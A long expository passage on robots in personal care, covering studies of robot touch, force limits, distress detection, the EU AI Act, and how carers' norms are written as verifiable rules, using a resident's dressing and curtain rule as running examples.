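The preference for practical touch has held up in at least one later study. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, showed 163 people online two videos of a robot with a young male patient. In one, it held his wrist to take his temperature, and in the other it patted his arm because he was worried about his migraines. Viewers who saw the robot make contact rated the temperature-taking touch more appropriate (7.32 on a nine-point scale, against 4.50 for the pat) and more natural (4.92 against 3.32).

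The effect of touch also depended on the robot's appearance. Touch made Nao, a small humanoid, seem warmer and more competent, but did not change how people saw Stretch, a wheeled pole with a gripper. These impressions came from people watching a stranger on a screen, so they are better evidence of what looks proper than of how a touch feels.

People sometimes like being touched by a robot that is trying to comfort them. In Hoffmann and Krämer's experiment, Nao patted 24 students on the hand four times during a talk about their studies, while another 24 had the same talk without contact. Nobody pulled away, and most of those touched smiled or laughed. They felt better during the conversation than the other students did, but didn't rate the robot more highly. One woman said she was terrified at first because she thought the robot had broken. Hoffmann and Krämer excluded another participant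 who strongly disliked touch. That is reasonable for reducing noise in an experiment, but a care home also has to look after people who dislike touch.

Nao also asked the students whether they were interested in a course in business English. Among those who gave a clear answer, 17 of the 21 whose hands it touched said yes, compared with 10 of the 21 it did not touch. Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that robots could use touch to encourage people to take their medicine or to exercise. But if a pat on the hand makes people more likely to agree, a robot that pats Mrs Hall while asking to wash her puts pressure on her to agree, and her yes is weaker evidence of what she wants. When asking permission for intimate care, the robot should not touch her.

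Comfort may also depend on there being some distress to relieve. In *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction* (Willemse and van Erp, 2018), 67 people aged 18 to 78 watched a frightening film with a Nao robot on the arm of the sofa. The robot spoke soothing words to all of them and touched about half. Touch reduced their bodily signs of stress and made the bond with the robot feel more intimate, whether or not they had got to know it beforehand. An earlier experiment with a similar film found no such benefit, so the effect is not dependable.

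The students Cody touched had no such worry for the robot to soothe. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) suggests that people's response to an affective touch may depend on whether its purpose matches what they want at the time, which would fit both results. A robot can't count on knowing what a person wants, so it is safer for it to make necessary touches gentle and to hold someone's hand only when they reach out or ask.

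Very little of this research involves frail people. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) describes a nursing-home trial in which four older people chose how to walk with Pepper. One was confident enough to walk beside it with a hand on its shoulder, and the other three preferred no contact. Four people are too few to establish a general preference, but their choices are a reason not to assume that residents will react like students.

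### How a robot limits force

Cody also shows a simple way for a machine to press gently. Its joints behaved like soft springs. The stiffness of its hand in the direction of the forearm was below 60 newtons per metre, so if a student had raised her arm five centimetres into it, the push would have grown by less than 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. Using a force sensor at the wrist, the robot pressed down a little when the force fell below 1 newton and lifted when it rose above 3. The average force was 2.44 newtons. The robot would have ended the movement if the force had exceeded 30 newtons, and an experimenter sat ready with a stop button. Nobody reported pain, and several students were surprised by how light the touch was.

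A force limit doesn't guarantee comfort, because the same force can be spread out or concentrated. Cody's plate measured 7.8 by 12.5 centimetres, so lying flat it would have spread 2.44 newtons over almost 100 square centimetres. A twisted seam pressing with the same force on one square centimetre would produce about 100 times the pressure, and old skin tears easily. Safety standards for care robots mainly address injury, but a person can be very uncomfortable long before they are injured.

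Dressing is harder than wiping because the robot pulls on the person through cloth. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2024), Zhanyi Sun and colleagues trained a robot in simulation to draw a sleeve up an arm using its camera. Simulators model the force of cloth on skin poorly, so the team trained a second program on real dressing trials to predict it. At each step, the robot looks for a movement close to the one its camera-based program outputs, but with a predicted force below the limit. It can therefore change course before the sleeve snags, whereas Cody could only react to force it had already measured. In 240 dressing trials with ten people, the combined method did much better than earlier ones.

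People also move while someone dresses them. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), Alexis Hao and colleagues addressed this by taking a policy trained in simulation and adjusting it with a small amount of real vision and force data. They tested it in 264 trials with two long-sleeved garments, on 12 people who moved their arms in various ways. Adapting to a moving arm is progress, but a person may move her arm to scratch her nose or because she wants the robot to stop. A robot that follows the arm equally smoothly in both cases would miss her refusal.

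Bathing robots rely more on soft materials. RABBIT, which Rishabh Madan and colleagues presented in 2024, washes, rinses and dries skin with a soft tool on a compliant arm. It combines colour and thermal images to tell dry, soapy and wet skin apart. Twelve people, one with severe mobility limitations, tried it and generally found it comfortable. Many similar studies include nobody with such limitations, but one person is still far too few to show how the robot would suit people with contractures, spasms or fragile skin.

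None of these limits would reliably protect Mrs Hall's shoulder. Her pain depends largely on how far the joint turns, and a robot could raise her arm to a painful angle while pulling very lightly. It would also need a limit on the angle, which a physiotherapist could measure and enter. That limit would be too high on mornings when her shoulder is worse, so the robot still has to notice when something hurts.

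### Reading distress

The most direct sign of discomfort is physical resistance. If Mrs Hall pulls her arm back or stiffens, the robot's force and position sensors register it within a fraction of a second, and the robot can stop without inferring her emotions. This fails with someone who is too weak to pull away or who has learned to put up with discomfort.

A wearable sensor could avoid this problem because nobody has to move for it to work, but Chen and colleagues' results are discouraging. Skin conductance rose while Cody wiped the arm in all four versions of the experiment, although no student reported discomfort. The sensor detected arousal, which can be fear, surprise or amusement, so a robot that stopped at every rise would have stopped for people who were content. Faults also left usable recordings from only 40 of the 56 students, even though they were lying still in a laboratory.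 During a wash, a wet wrist and a moving arm would make the recordings less reliable, and some heart medicines slow the pulse.

Human carers read several signs together. PAINAD, a scale that nurses use for people with advanced dementia, gives zero to two points each for breathing, moaning and similar sounds, facial expression, body language, and how easily someone can console the person. It requires no special equipment, but scoring the last item requires trying to console the person, and the total is meant to measure pain but can also be high when the person is afraid.

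Software can take over part of this work. PainChek, an app for assessing pain in people who can't describe it, analyses a short video of the face for nine small movements, such as a lowered brow. The carer fills in the other 33 of its 42 items, which cover voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the state of the body. These include everything that depends on knowing what the person is usually like.

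Older faces are particularly hard for software to read. Babak Taati and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (2019) that software for locating the eyes, brows and mouth was less accurate on older people with dementia than on older people without it. Errors in locating these features carry over into any judgment about expression. Siavash Rezaei and colleagues later trained a pain detector on video of older people with and without dementia. It compares each face with the same person's face at another time, which reduces the effect of permanent wrinkles or a drooping mouth. It clearly outperformed earlier methods, especially on people with dementia, though the face of a resident sitting in a chair is easier to read than a wet face half hidden by a towel.

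In a 2007 study, Miriam Kunz and colleagues applied pressure to people's skin and found that those with dementia showed stronger facial reactions to pain than healthy people of similar age. But Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face so that pain hardly shows. A detector tuned to one of these groups could badly misjudge pain in the other.

Emotions are even harder to detect. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people often don't scowl when angry or smile when happy, and that one expression can go with several emotions. Voices are similarly hard to interpret, partly because researchers have often trained software on actors. IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of emotional speech, was recorded with ten actors. An actor's angry voice is probably a poor guide to a low moan from Mr Dale, who may moan when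 he is enjoying the warm water.

A robot therefore has better grounds for treating such signs as reasons to slow down and check than for trying to name the feeling behind them.

### What EU law requires

The difference between detecting a sign and naming a feeling also matters under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data from the face, voice or pulse. Its explanatory recitals exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. They also exclude detecting an obvious expression or movement, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A robot therefore probably meets the definition if it infers from a person's face that they are frightened, but probably doesn't if it only stops when an arm jerks back or when software detects pain.

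Three sets of provisions matter here, and they have different dates:

- Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A resident isn't at work, but the care assistant beside her is, so a robot that also analysed the assistant's mood could break the law.
- Since 2 August 2026 anyone who uses an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it. A notice at the door of the care home would mean little to Mr Dale.
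- The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and test for accuracy. Their data must also suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used, so a provider that sold a distress detector for dementia care after training it on young faces would have a problem.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The date for a particular care robot may depend on how the law classifies the whole machine. These duties do not cover Mrs Hall directly, since she lives in England,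 but a manufacturer that wants to sell in both England and the EU would probably build one robot to meet the stricter rules.

### A week of washes

Suppose a robot washes a care-home resident for 20 minutes every morning and judges every ten seconds whether she is distressed. It makes 120 judgments a day, or 840 a week. Suppose she really is distressed in 5% of these intervals, close to the share of bath time that Gozalo and colleagues recorded as physical aggression before staff training. Each week, she is distressed in 42 intervals and calm in 798.

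If the detector caught 90% of distressed intervals and wrongly raised an alarm in 5% of calm ones, then in a week the robot would stop correctly about 38 times, miss distress about four times, and stop about 40 times when the person was calm. More than half of its stops would be mistakes, nearly six per wash. The 90% and 5% rates are invented, and are probably better than a real detector would achieve on a wet face.

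The table compares this case with two variations. In one, the same detector monitors someone who is rarely distressed. In the other, the manufacturer has made the detector less sensitive, so it picks up only 70% of distress but raises false alarms in 1% of calm intervals.

| Per week, with assumed rates | Intervals with distress | Correct stops | Missed distress | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
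| Sensitive detector, often distressed resident | 42 | 38 | 4 | 40 |
| Sensitive detector, seldom distressed resident | 4 | 4 | 0 | 42 |
| Less sensitive detector, often distressed resident | 42 | 29 | 13 | 8 |

For the calm resident, more than nine in ten stops would be false, even though the detector is no worse than before. She has so many calm intervals that even a small error rate produces dozens of false alarms. If each stop and question took 20 seconds, her wash would last two minutes longer. She would spend that time wet and probably getting cold, so the checks would make her less comfortable.

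The less sensitive detector would be more pleasant to live with, and staff who had watched 40 needless stops might well ask for it. But with it, the robot would carry on through distress 13 times a week instead of four. The earlier example of a push that might be a refusal treated one miss as 50 times as bad as one needless stop. With the same weight here, the sensitive detector is clearly better, with a weekly harm of about 250 compared with 638 for the less sensitive one.

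The robot can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in steps. At the first alarm, it could slow down and ease its pressure without speaking. If the alarm continued, it could ask the person whether she was uncomfortable. It could stop at once if she pulled away or told it to. Waiting for a second alarm before asking would filter out brief errors, but not lasting ones. If a stroke has left one side of a woman's mouth drooping and the software classifies this as a grimace, it will probably do so in every interval of every wash until someone who knows her face corrects it.

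## How can unspoken norms of care be written as rules for a robot?

Once a robot has detected a grimace or heard a request, it needs an instruction about what to do next. Townsend and colleagues proposed a five-stage method for turning carers' unspoken norms into such instructions. They applied it to the question of whether a robot that dresses someone should open the curtains whenever she tells it to.

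### From a principle to a curtain

The robot's developers write the rules together with carers, people who will use the robot, lawyers and ethicists. The group works through these stages:

1. Choose the principles that matter where the robot will work. For the dressing robot, these are autonomy, privacy, doing good and avoiding harm.
2. Find a proxy for each principle, which is something a machine can act on that stands in for it. Match the proxies with what the robot can do, and write a first, simple rule for each match.
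3. Ask how following each rule could damage any of the principles.
4. Look for conflicts, where two principles call for different actions, and judge which matters more in this setting.
5. Add defeaters, which are "unless" clauses that suspend the rule or replace its response. Record how each one affects the principles, then take the longer rule back to stage 3.

When nobody has any more concerns about a rule, the group moves on to the next. People make all the judgments, although researchers have since tried using language models to draft rules. Townsend and colleagues don't expect discussion to settle everything, because people may find that they disagree more deeply than they thought. In that case, the group needs a policy for going ahead without agreement.

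Most of the translation from norms into rules happens in stage 2. Assent and the ability to give the robot instructions are both proxies for autonomy, and harm is divided into physical and psychological harm. Roboticists list what the machine can do, because a robot that can't read facial expressions can't follow a rule about them. Sometimes engineers add an ability because a rule requires it.

Privacy takes on a much narrower meaning as the principle is turned into actions for the robot. The principle covers a person's control over access to her body, room and data. In stage 2, the group separates visual from informational privacy and takes visual privacy to mean that nobody sees the person undressed. The robot can protect this by controlling the curtains or by using only voice when it calls its support team. The link between visual privacy and the curtains is then used to produce a rule.

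By this point the rules no longer mention a door, because closing one isn't among the robot's listed abilities. They also no longer cover a person's control over who sees her, since a closed curtain hides her but doesn't let her choose to be seen. Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of rules about privacy won't capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

### The curtain rule

The first version of the rule is based on autonomy, so the robot opens the curtains when the person tells it to. In stage 3, the group notices that people outside might see her undressed. In stage 4, it decides that privacy matters more than autonomy while someone is getting dressed. In stage 5, it therefore adds a defeater, an exception that makes the robot refuse if she is undressed and tell her why. Townsend and colleagues record this as good for privacy and for explaining the robot's decisions, but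 bad for autonomy and psychological health.

The group then takes the longer rule back to stage 3 and sees that a refusal could upset her badly. It treats this as a serious harm and adds a second defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if she is highly distressed. This defeater is good for autonomy and psychological health but bad for privacy.

| The person asks for open curtains | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
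|---|---|---|
| Dressed | The robot opens them | The robot opens them |
| Undressed | The robot refuses and explains | The robot opens them |

Distress makes a difference only when the person is undressed. Even then, someone moderately upset gets the same refusal as someone perfectly calm.

### Whose interest does the refusal serve?

Suppose Mrs Hall is sitting on her bed in her underwear and asks the robot to open the curtains for the morning sun, knowing that the window faces the street. If the robot refuses, fewer people will see her, but she will have less say over who does. People can normally waive their own privacy, so it is hard to justify the refusal as protecting hers.

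She might have forgotten she is undressed, or not know that people can see in, but a warning would be enough in either case. If she lacked the capacity to decide, someone would have to consider her best interests, and a closed curtain might well serve them. The neighbours might prefer not to see her, and the care company might want to avoid complaints, but those interests, though real, aren't hers. The robot's explanation is also untrue, since it can open the curtains and will if she becomes upset enough.

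Townsend and colleagues don't discuss waiving privacy. They justify the refusal by saying that privacy is important during dressing, and say that the people writing the rules should negotiate such trade-offs. But in some of their other examples, the person can override the rule. The robot keeps personal information confidential unless she permits disclosure, and it picks clothing to suit her culture and gender unless she advises otherwise. The curtain rule could have a similar exception for someone who knows that people may see in and still wants daylight. This would also prevent most of the distress that the second defeater deals with, because the robot would no longer refuse her.

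A similar conflict arises, with more at stake, when a person declines her medicine. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues make the robot's response depend partly on how urgent the medicine is. Closing a curtain is rarely urgent, so it is a weak reason to override anyone with capacity.

### Does the rule reward distress?

Under the printed rule, the robot refuses a woman who politely asks three times for the curtain to be opened, but opens it if she screams. People could learn that screaming works. The rule also disadvantages anyone who hides distress or whose face is stiff from illness. Townsend and colleagues justify the exception as a way to prevent psychological harm, but they don't consider whether it rewards distress. A human carer would also open the curtain rather than let somebody scream, but she would probably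 do so much earlier.

A bigger problem is that the rule depends on whether the person is highly distressed but not on why. If Mrs Hall asks for daylight and then cries out because her shoulder hurts, the robot exposes her to view from the street, even though this won't ease her pain. Someone who is frightened and confused may be the least able to judge whether she minds being seen, yet this exception removes her protection. To apply it, the robot also has to monitor her face, voice or pulse, so sparing her distress takes away some of her informational privacy. Another of the paper's rules requires the robot to tell her when it uses emotion recognition for this purpose.

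Distress has the opposite effect in an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), where a medical robot examines a patient within five minutes of meeting them unless the patient is stressed. The two rules are consistent if distress is a reason to stop whatever is upsetting the person, whether that is an examination or a refusal. But a robot could follow that principle only if it knew what was upsetting the person.

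Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), who developed the rule, describe it inconsistently in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They state the rule with the distress exception, but in their description of the robot's control software, the robot refuses anyone who is underdressed or highly distressed. One of the two versions is presumably a mistake.

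### Dark rooms, high floors and nightdresses

Townsend and colleagues suggest another defeater for when the lights are off at night, since the robot can then open the curtains without exposing anyone. But the rule applies when the person makes a request, so it doesn't make the robot close the curtains again if somebody later switches on a lamp, which would need a separate rule.

A companion rule tells the robot to close the curtains when it dresses someone, unless it is on the third floor or above. The paper doesn't mention taller buildings nearby, so a robot following this rule would leave the curtains open opposite a tower block. The rule is also ambiguous, because the third floor is one storey lower in America than in Britain. The exception doesn't apply to the rule about requests, so on the fifth floor the robot could dress Mrs Hall with the curtains open, but if they were closed and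 she asked for daylight halfway through, it would refuse to open them.

Height is a stand-in for whether anyone outside can see her. Whoever installs the robot can easily get a better one by looking out of the window and recording whether anyone could see in.

"Undressed" can be a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) lets the person give each kind of clothing a score and choose the total that counts as dressed. In the paper's example, a top scores 0.4, a skirt or trousers 0.5, nightwear 0.8 and a dress 1, and the person sets the threshold at 0.8. A blouse and skirt add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed, but a skirt alone is not enough. A nightdress just meets the threshold, so the robot would open the curtains for Mrs Hall before she had changed. If she disliked that, she could lower the score for nightwear, which would give her back some of the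 control that the curtain rule takes away.

Their treatment of distress is weaker. The software combines the person's age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate into a number between 0 and 1, and counts anything above 0.6 as high distress. They chose 0.6 because their model gives high distress more weight than medium distress above that point, so the threshold reflects how the model is built rather than how much anyone is suffering. If an undressed woman asked for the curtains to be opened, the robot would refuse at a score of 0.59 but open them at 0.61. Her heart rate might also be up because she had just climbed out of bed, not because she was distressed.

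### A language for rules

A programmer can't do much with a rule in ordinary English until its terms and time limits are exact. Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists to develop a small language for writing rules this exactly. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) demonstrates the current method and tools on a robot that helps people dress.

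A rule begins with "when" and an event, such as a request. "And" can add a condition about a measure, which is a value the robot reads from its sensors or software. "Then" introduces the response, "within" sets a time limit for it, and "unless" introduces an exception, called a defeater. "Otherwise" gives the response to use if the robot misses the time limit. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. A measure can be a yes or no, a number, or a position on an ordered scale such as low, medium and high. The robot reads some measures directly, such as room temperature, but has to infer others, such as distress, so a rule that looks exact can still depend on a guess.

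In this language, the curtain rule gives the robot 60 seconds to open the curtains, or 30 seconds to refuse if the person is underdressed. If her distress is above medium, the robot has 60 seconds to open them even if she is underdressed.

A sensible rule can suit one person and hurt another. One rule gives the robot two minutes to finish dressing someone who is underdressed, but only 90 seconds if the room is below 19°C and 60 seconds if it is below 17°C. Most people would be glad to spend less time undressed in the cold, but rushing would hurt Mrs Hall's shoulder. Her human carer dealt with the cold by switching on the heater.

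The following rules are illustrations for Mrs Hall's morning, and no robot uses them.

```
PERMISSION (illustration)
when SleeveReady then LowerSleeve within 2 seconds
  unless armAnswer > refused then AskPermission within 5 seconds
  unless armAnswer > unclear then GuideArm within 10 seconds

PRIVACY (illustration)
when DressingAgreed and windowOverlooked
then CloseCurtains within 30 seconds
  unless wantsDaylight then WarnAndConfirm within 5 seconds

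COMFORT (illustration)
when DressingAgreed and roomTemperature < 19
then TurnOnHeater within 10 seconds
  unless saysWarmEnough then StartDressing within 60 seconds
```

In the permission rule, "armAnswer" can be refused, unclear or agreed, in ascending order. If Mrs Hall has refused, the robot lowers the sleeve. If she has said nothing, it asks. If she has agreed, it guides her arm. The rule starts from the most cautious response, so the robot needs a reason to do more. In the privacy rule, the robot warns her that people can see in and asks whether she still wants the curtains open.

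The permission rule has a serious gap because it tells the robot when to guide her arm but doesn't forbid it to do so at other times. In this language, a ban has to be written with "not" and given a time limit, because an unlimited ban would disable that ability for good. A rule could keep the robot away from her arm for 60 seconds after she refuses, but the ban would then lapse even if she hadn't changed her mind, unless the designers added further rules to renew it.

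Leaving out a response can also change what a rule means. In one of Getir Yaman and colleagues' examples, the robot must call support within a minute of a fall, unless the person hasn't assented to such calls, unless it is an emergency. In ordinary English, the emergency restores the duty to call, and the paper explains the rule that way. But in the rule language, an "unless" without a "then" removes the duty, so the rule as written doesn't require the robot to call in an emergency if the person hasn't assented. Adding "then" and the call at the end would fix this. Tools such as *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) search sets of rules for conflicts and gaps.

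Such rules don't set a system's overall objectives, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). A robot could therefore follow all three example rules and still count Mrs Hall's refusal as a failed dressing.

### What "unless" means

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translated such rules into logic so that ordinary reasoning software could apply them. They first had to decide what "unless" means. Strictly, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" covers only the case where she isn't in Rome. Most people also conclude that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from there.

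Similarly, the rule "the robot opens the curtains unless the person is undressed" doesn't specify what the robot does if the person is undressed. A clause beginning with "in which case" can specify this. On this account, "A unless B, in which case C" means that if B is false, then A, and if B is true, then C.

The curtain rule has one "unless" inside another. If *a* means that the person asks for open curtains, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed, the rule unfolds into three lines:

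- If *a* and *d*, open the curtains.
- If *a*, not *d* and not *h*, keep them closed and explain why.
- If *a*, not *d* and *h*, open the curtains.

In general, a rule has a trigger C₀ with a response O₀, and its *i*th defeater has a condition Cᵢ and a response Oᵢ. The robot must give response Oᵢ if all the conditions from C₀ to Cᵢ hold and Cᵢ₊₁ doesn't. If every condition holds, it must give the last response. A rule with *n* defeaters therefore becomes *n* + 1 lines, exactly one of which applies whenever the trigger occurs.

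This nesting can mislead someone who writes rules in English. Suppose the second defeater made the robot call a human carer when the person is highly distressed. On the nested reading, the second defeater is considered only if the first applies, so the robot would call a carer only if she was also undressed. If she was dressed and sobbing, it would open the curtains and call nobody. The rule's writer may well have meant it to call someone in both cases. Getir Yaman and colleagues' language has curly brackets to mark which response an "unless" belongs to.

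The rules also determine what the robot does when information is missing. In Troquard and colleagues' example programs, the robot treats a person as undressed unless it has a record that she is dressed, and treats her as highly distressed only if it has a record that she is. If its sensors failed, it would treat everyone as undressed and calm, and refuse every request. A designer might want this because it protects privacy, but should choose it deliberately.

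Assadi and Inverardi object to this use of "unless" because chaining it as a logical "or" can produce inconsistencies. They rewrite the rule using "if" and "else": if the person is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she isn't highly distressed, keep them closed; else open them. This version gives the same result in all four cells of the table but leaves out the robot's explanation. Their objection applies to "unless" on its own, but with "in which case" added, Troquard and colleagues' definition already works like "if" and "else", so for this rule the choice is mainly about readability. The lawyers, ethicists and others who helped to design the rule language strongly preferred "unless", especially for rules with several exceptions. That is a good reason to keep it, because people need to understand a rule before they can object to it.

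### Can anyone finish the list?

The curtain rule has two exceptions and probably needs several more, for cases where the person knowingly waives her privacy, the room is dark, nobody can see in through the window, or the distress has some other cause. Each of these exceptions may need exceptions of its own. Philosophers disagree about whether such a list could ever be complete.

Townsend and colleagues start from the seven basic duties W. D. Ross listed in *The Right and the Good* (1930): keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and avoiding harm. Ross didn't rank them, so when they conflict, a person has to judge which matters most in that case. His list doesn't include autonomy or privacy, so a carer following it has a direct reason to keep Mrs Hall comfortable but only indirect reasons to ask her permission or close the curtains. Townsend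 and colleagues therefore add principles from bioethics, law, professional codes and local custom, and they leave the longer list unranked too.

Even if the principles were complete, the rules for applying them might not be. The philosopher and logician John Horty considered a rule with every exception built in, and wrote in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that "No satisfactory rule of this form has ever been displayed". He doubted that anyone could state such a rule with confidence, let alone learn it or reason with it. His own theory treats rules as defaults, which a person follows unless another reason defeats them.

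Particularists go further and doubt that moral judgment depends on principles at all. Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. Being told what comes next reassures Mrs Hall, for example, but it might frighten a man who dreads each new movement. For him the announcement would itself be harmful, not a benefit outweighed by something else. On this view, a skilled carer sees what each situation requires, and a list of rules can record only some of what she sees.

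In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a finite set of finite principles can express moral understanding, because a principle can refer to exceptions without listing them. A principle about curtains might be: "If opening them would expose her, and nothing else about the situation defeats this as a reason, keep them closed." That principle is short and could well be true, but a robot can't apply it unless it can tell whether anything else in the situation defeats the reason, which is the problem the list of exceptions was meant to solve. McKeever and Ridge could therefore be right about human morality without making the robot's rules any easier for an engineer to write.

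Townsend and colleagues side mostly with Horty. They call the process of specifying a principle indefinite, meaning that people can always extend it and can never build in every exception. But the rules have to be finite, because people with limited time and memory must learn and use them. The group should stop when it is reasonably obvious that a rule needs no further relevant refinement, or when more work wouldn't make it more confident.

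This answer is practical, since engineers have to stop somewhere, but its weakness is that it depends on whose confidence counts. A group can easily become confident because nobody in it has ever needed help with dressing. Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts in psychology, law, ethics and engineering to write rules for their dressing robot, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as a carer or as someone who needs care. They produced 14 rules, eight of which involved abilities the robot didn't have. Someone who had been dressed by a stranger would probably have asked early on why she couldn't have her own curtains open. The five-stage method itself calls for users and carers to take part.

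Nobody can foresee every exception, so it helps if people can correct the rules after the robot has started work. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, present a system in which rules can be added or removed while the machine is running, and demonstrate it with firefighting drones. For a robot in Mrs Hall's bedroom, the care company would have to decide who may change a rule, and she should be told about any change before it takes effect.

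## How can anyone check that a robot keeps these norms?

Adding an exception to fix one of a robot's rules can create a conflict with another rule. People checking 30 or 40 rules by hand will miss some of these conflicts, so researchers have built software to look for them. Other software checks the robot's design against the rules, or intervenes while the robot is working. None of this software can supply a norm that nobody wrote down. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), engineers need precise and complete requirements before they can verify anything, but it is very hard to write requirements that capture what any human would find obviously reasonable.

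### Four ways for a set of rules to go wrong

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, look for four faults:

- conflict: a situation can arise in which the robot cannot obey every rule
- redundancy: the other rules already require everything that this rule requires
- insufficiency: the robot can obey every rule and still do something that people wanted to prevent
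- over-restriction: the rules stop the robot doing something it is there to do

Redundancy is the mildest of these problems. A redundant rule does no harm in itself, but it makes the list take longer to review, and someone may later update one copy and forget the other.

Rules that look sensible individually can be over-restrictive together. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the rule writers also wanted it to stay for at least half an hour, it can't, even though no single rule forbids it.

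The permission rule written earlier for Mrs Hall is insufficient in this sense because it doesn't forbid the robot from guiding her arm after she has refused.

### How software finds the faults

A model checker works through every sequence of events that a model allows. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) used one to check the rules for a dressing robot. Their tool turns each rule into a small process that permits some events at each moment and blocks others. The tick of a clock counts as an event. The tool then combines the processes two at a time.

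Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids it to open them if the person is undressed. An undressed woman asks for the curtains to be opened, and the clock ticks three times. The first rule blocks a fourth tick because the three seconds are up, and the second blocks the opening. Nothing more can happen, so the checker reports a deadlock and prints the steps that led to it. To find redundancy, the checker compares what one rule allows by itself with what both allow together. If the robot must finish dressing someone within two minutes, a second rule that it must finish at some point is redundant, because the first already requires it.

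Checking rules in pairs misses faults that involve three or more rules. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 36 for nine rules to 19,900 for 200. But Getir Yaman and colleagues estimate that a laptop could check a set of 100 to 200 rules in tens of minutes at most.

Feng and colleagues use a satisfiability checker to examine all the rules together. Their tool translates the rules into logical formulas and tests whether any sequence of events, with its times and sensor readings, could make all of them true. To look for each fault, it adds a different statement to the formulas.

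| Fault | What the tool adds | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The event that triggers a particular rule happens | No sequence fits |
| Redundancy | The robot breaks a particular rule, which the tool has taken out of the set | No sequence fits |
| Insufficiency | The robot does something that people want to prevent | A sequence fits |
| Over-restriction | The robot does something it is there to do | No sequence fits |

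When a sequence reveals the fault, the tool prints that sequence as an example of what could go wrong. When the fault is that no sequence fits, the tool highlights the clauses responsible, so that a lawyer or ethicist can see which words to change.

The conflict test in the table finds only rules that can never apply without a breach. To find conflicts that arise in particular circumstances, the tool searches for a moment when one rule requires an action that another blocks. This search doesn't cover every type of conflict, so finding none is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the rules are free of conflict.

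Insufficiency is harder to rule out, because someone has to think of the danger first. If the team enters "the robot guides her arm after she has refused" as something to prevent, the checker will produce an example at once. Otherwise it will report nothing, because the formulas contain no facts about arms or refusals except those people enter.

### What the checks have found

The first version of the dressing robot's rule set had nine rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues found four conflicting pairs among them, including the curtain clash, and two redundant pairs.

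Feng and colleagues checked 233 rules for nine systems, from a triage service to a drone that looks for tree diseases, and found 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. The nine included two assistive-care robots, one for home care with 39 rules and one for dressing with 31 rules and 39 exceptions. The teams had already read, discussed and agreed on their rules without catching these faults.

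The people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper but worked separately from those who developed the method. They included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, but the paper doesn't list a carer or anyone who receives care. The total also counts a redundant rule the same as one that could leave someone injured on the floor.

### A fall, then a fire

The home-care robot comes from a project called ALMI. It is a wheeled machine with one arm, built as a prototype for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the person cook pasta, and it calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. It doesn't wash or dress anyone, but its rule about falls depends on permission. Calinescu and colleagues use two of its rules to show how the checks work:

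- Fall rule: when the robot detects a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes.
- Fire rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.

Suppose a man falls and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

```
Minutes after the fall       0     1     2     3     4     5
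Fall rule: must not call     |-----------------------|
Smoke alarm sounds                 *
Fire rule: must call               |-----------|
```

If the fire alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules, because the deadline for reporting the fire comes before the ban on calling ends or just as it ends. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both, but only by waiting another minute before it reports the fire.

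Calinescu and colleagues describe the ban as three minutes long when they discuss the clash, but their table of rules lists it as four. With a three-minute ban, only an alarm in the first minute would cause a clash.

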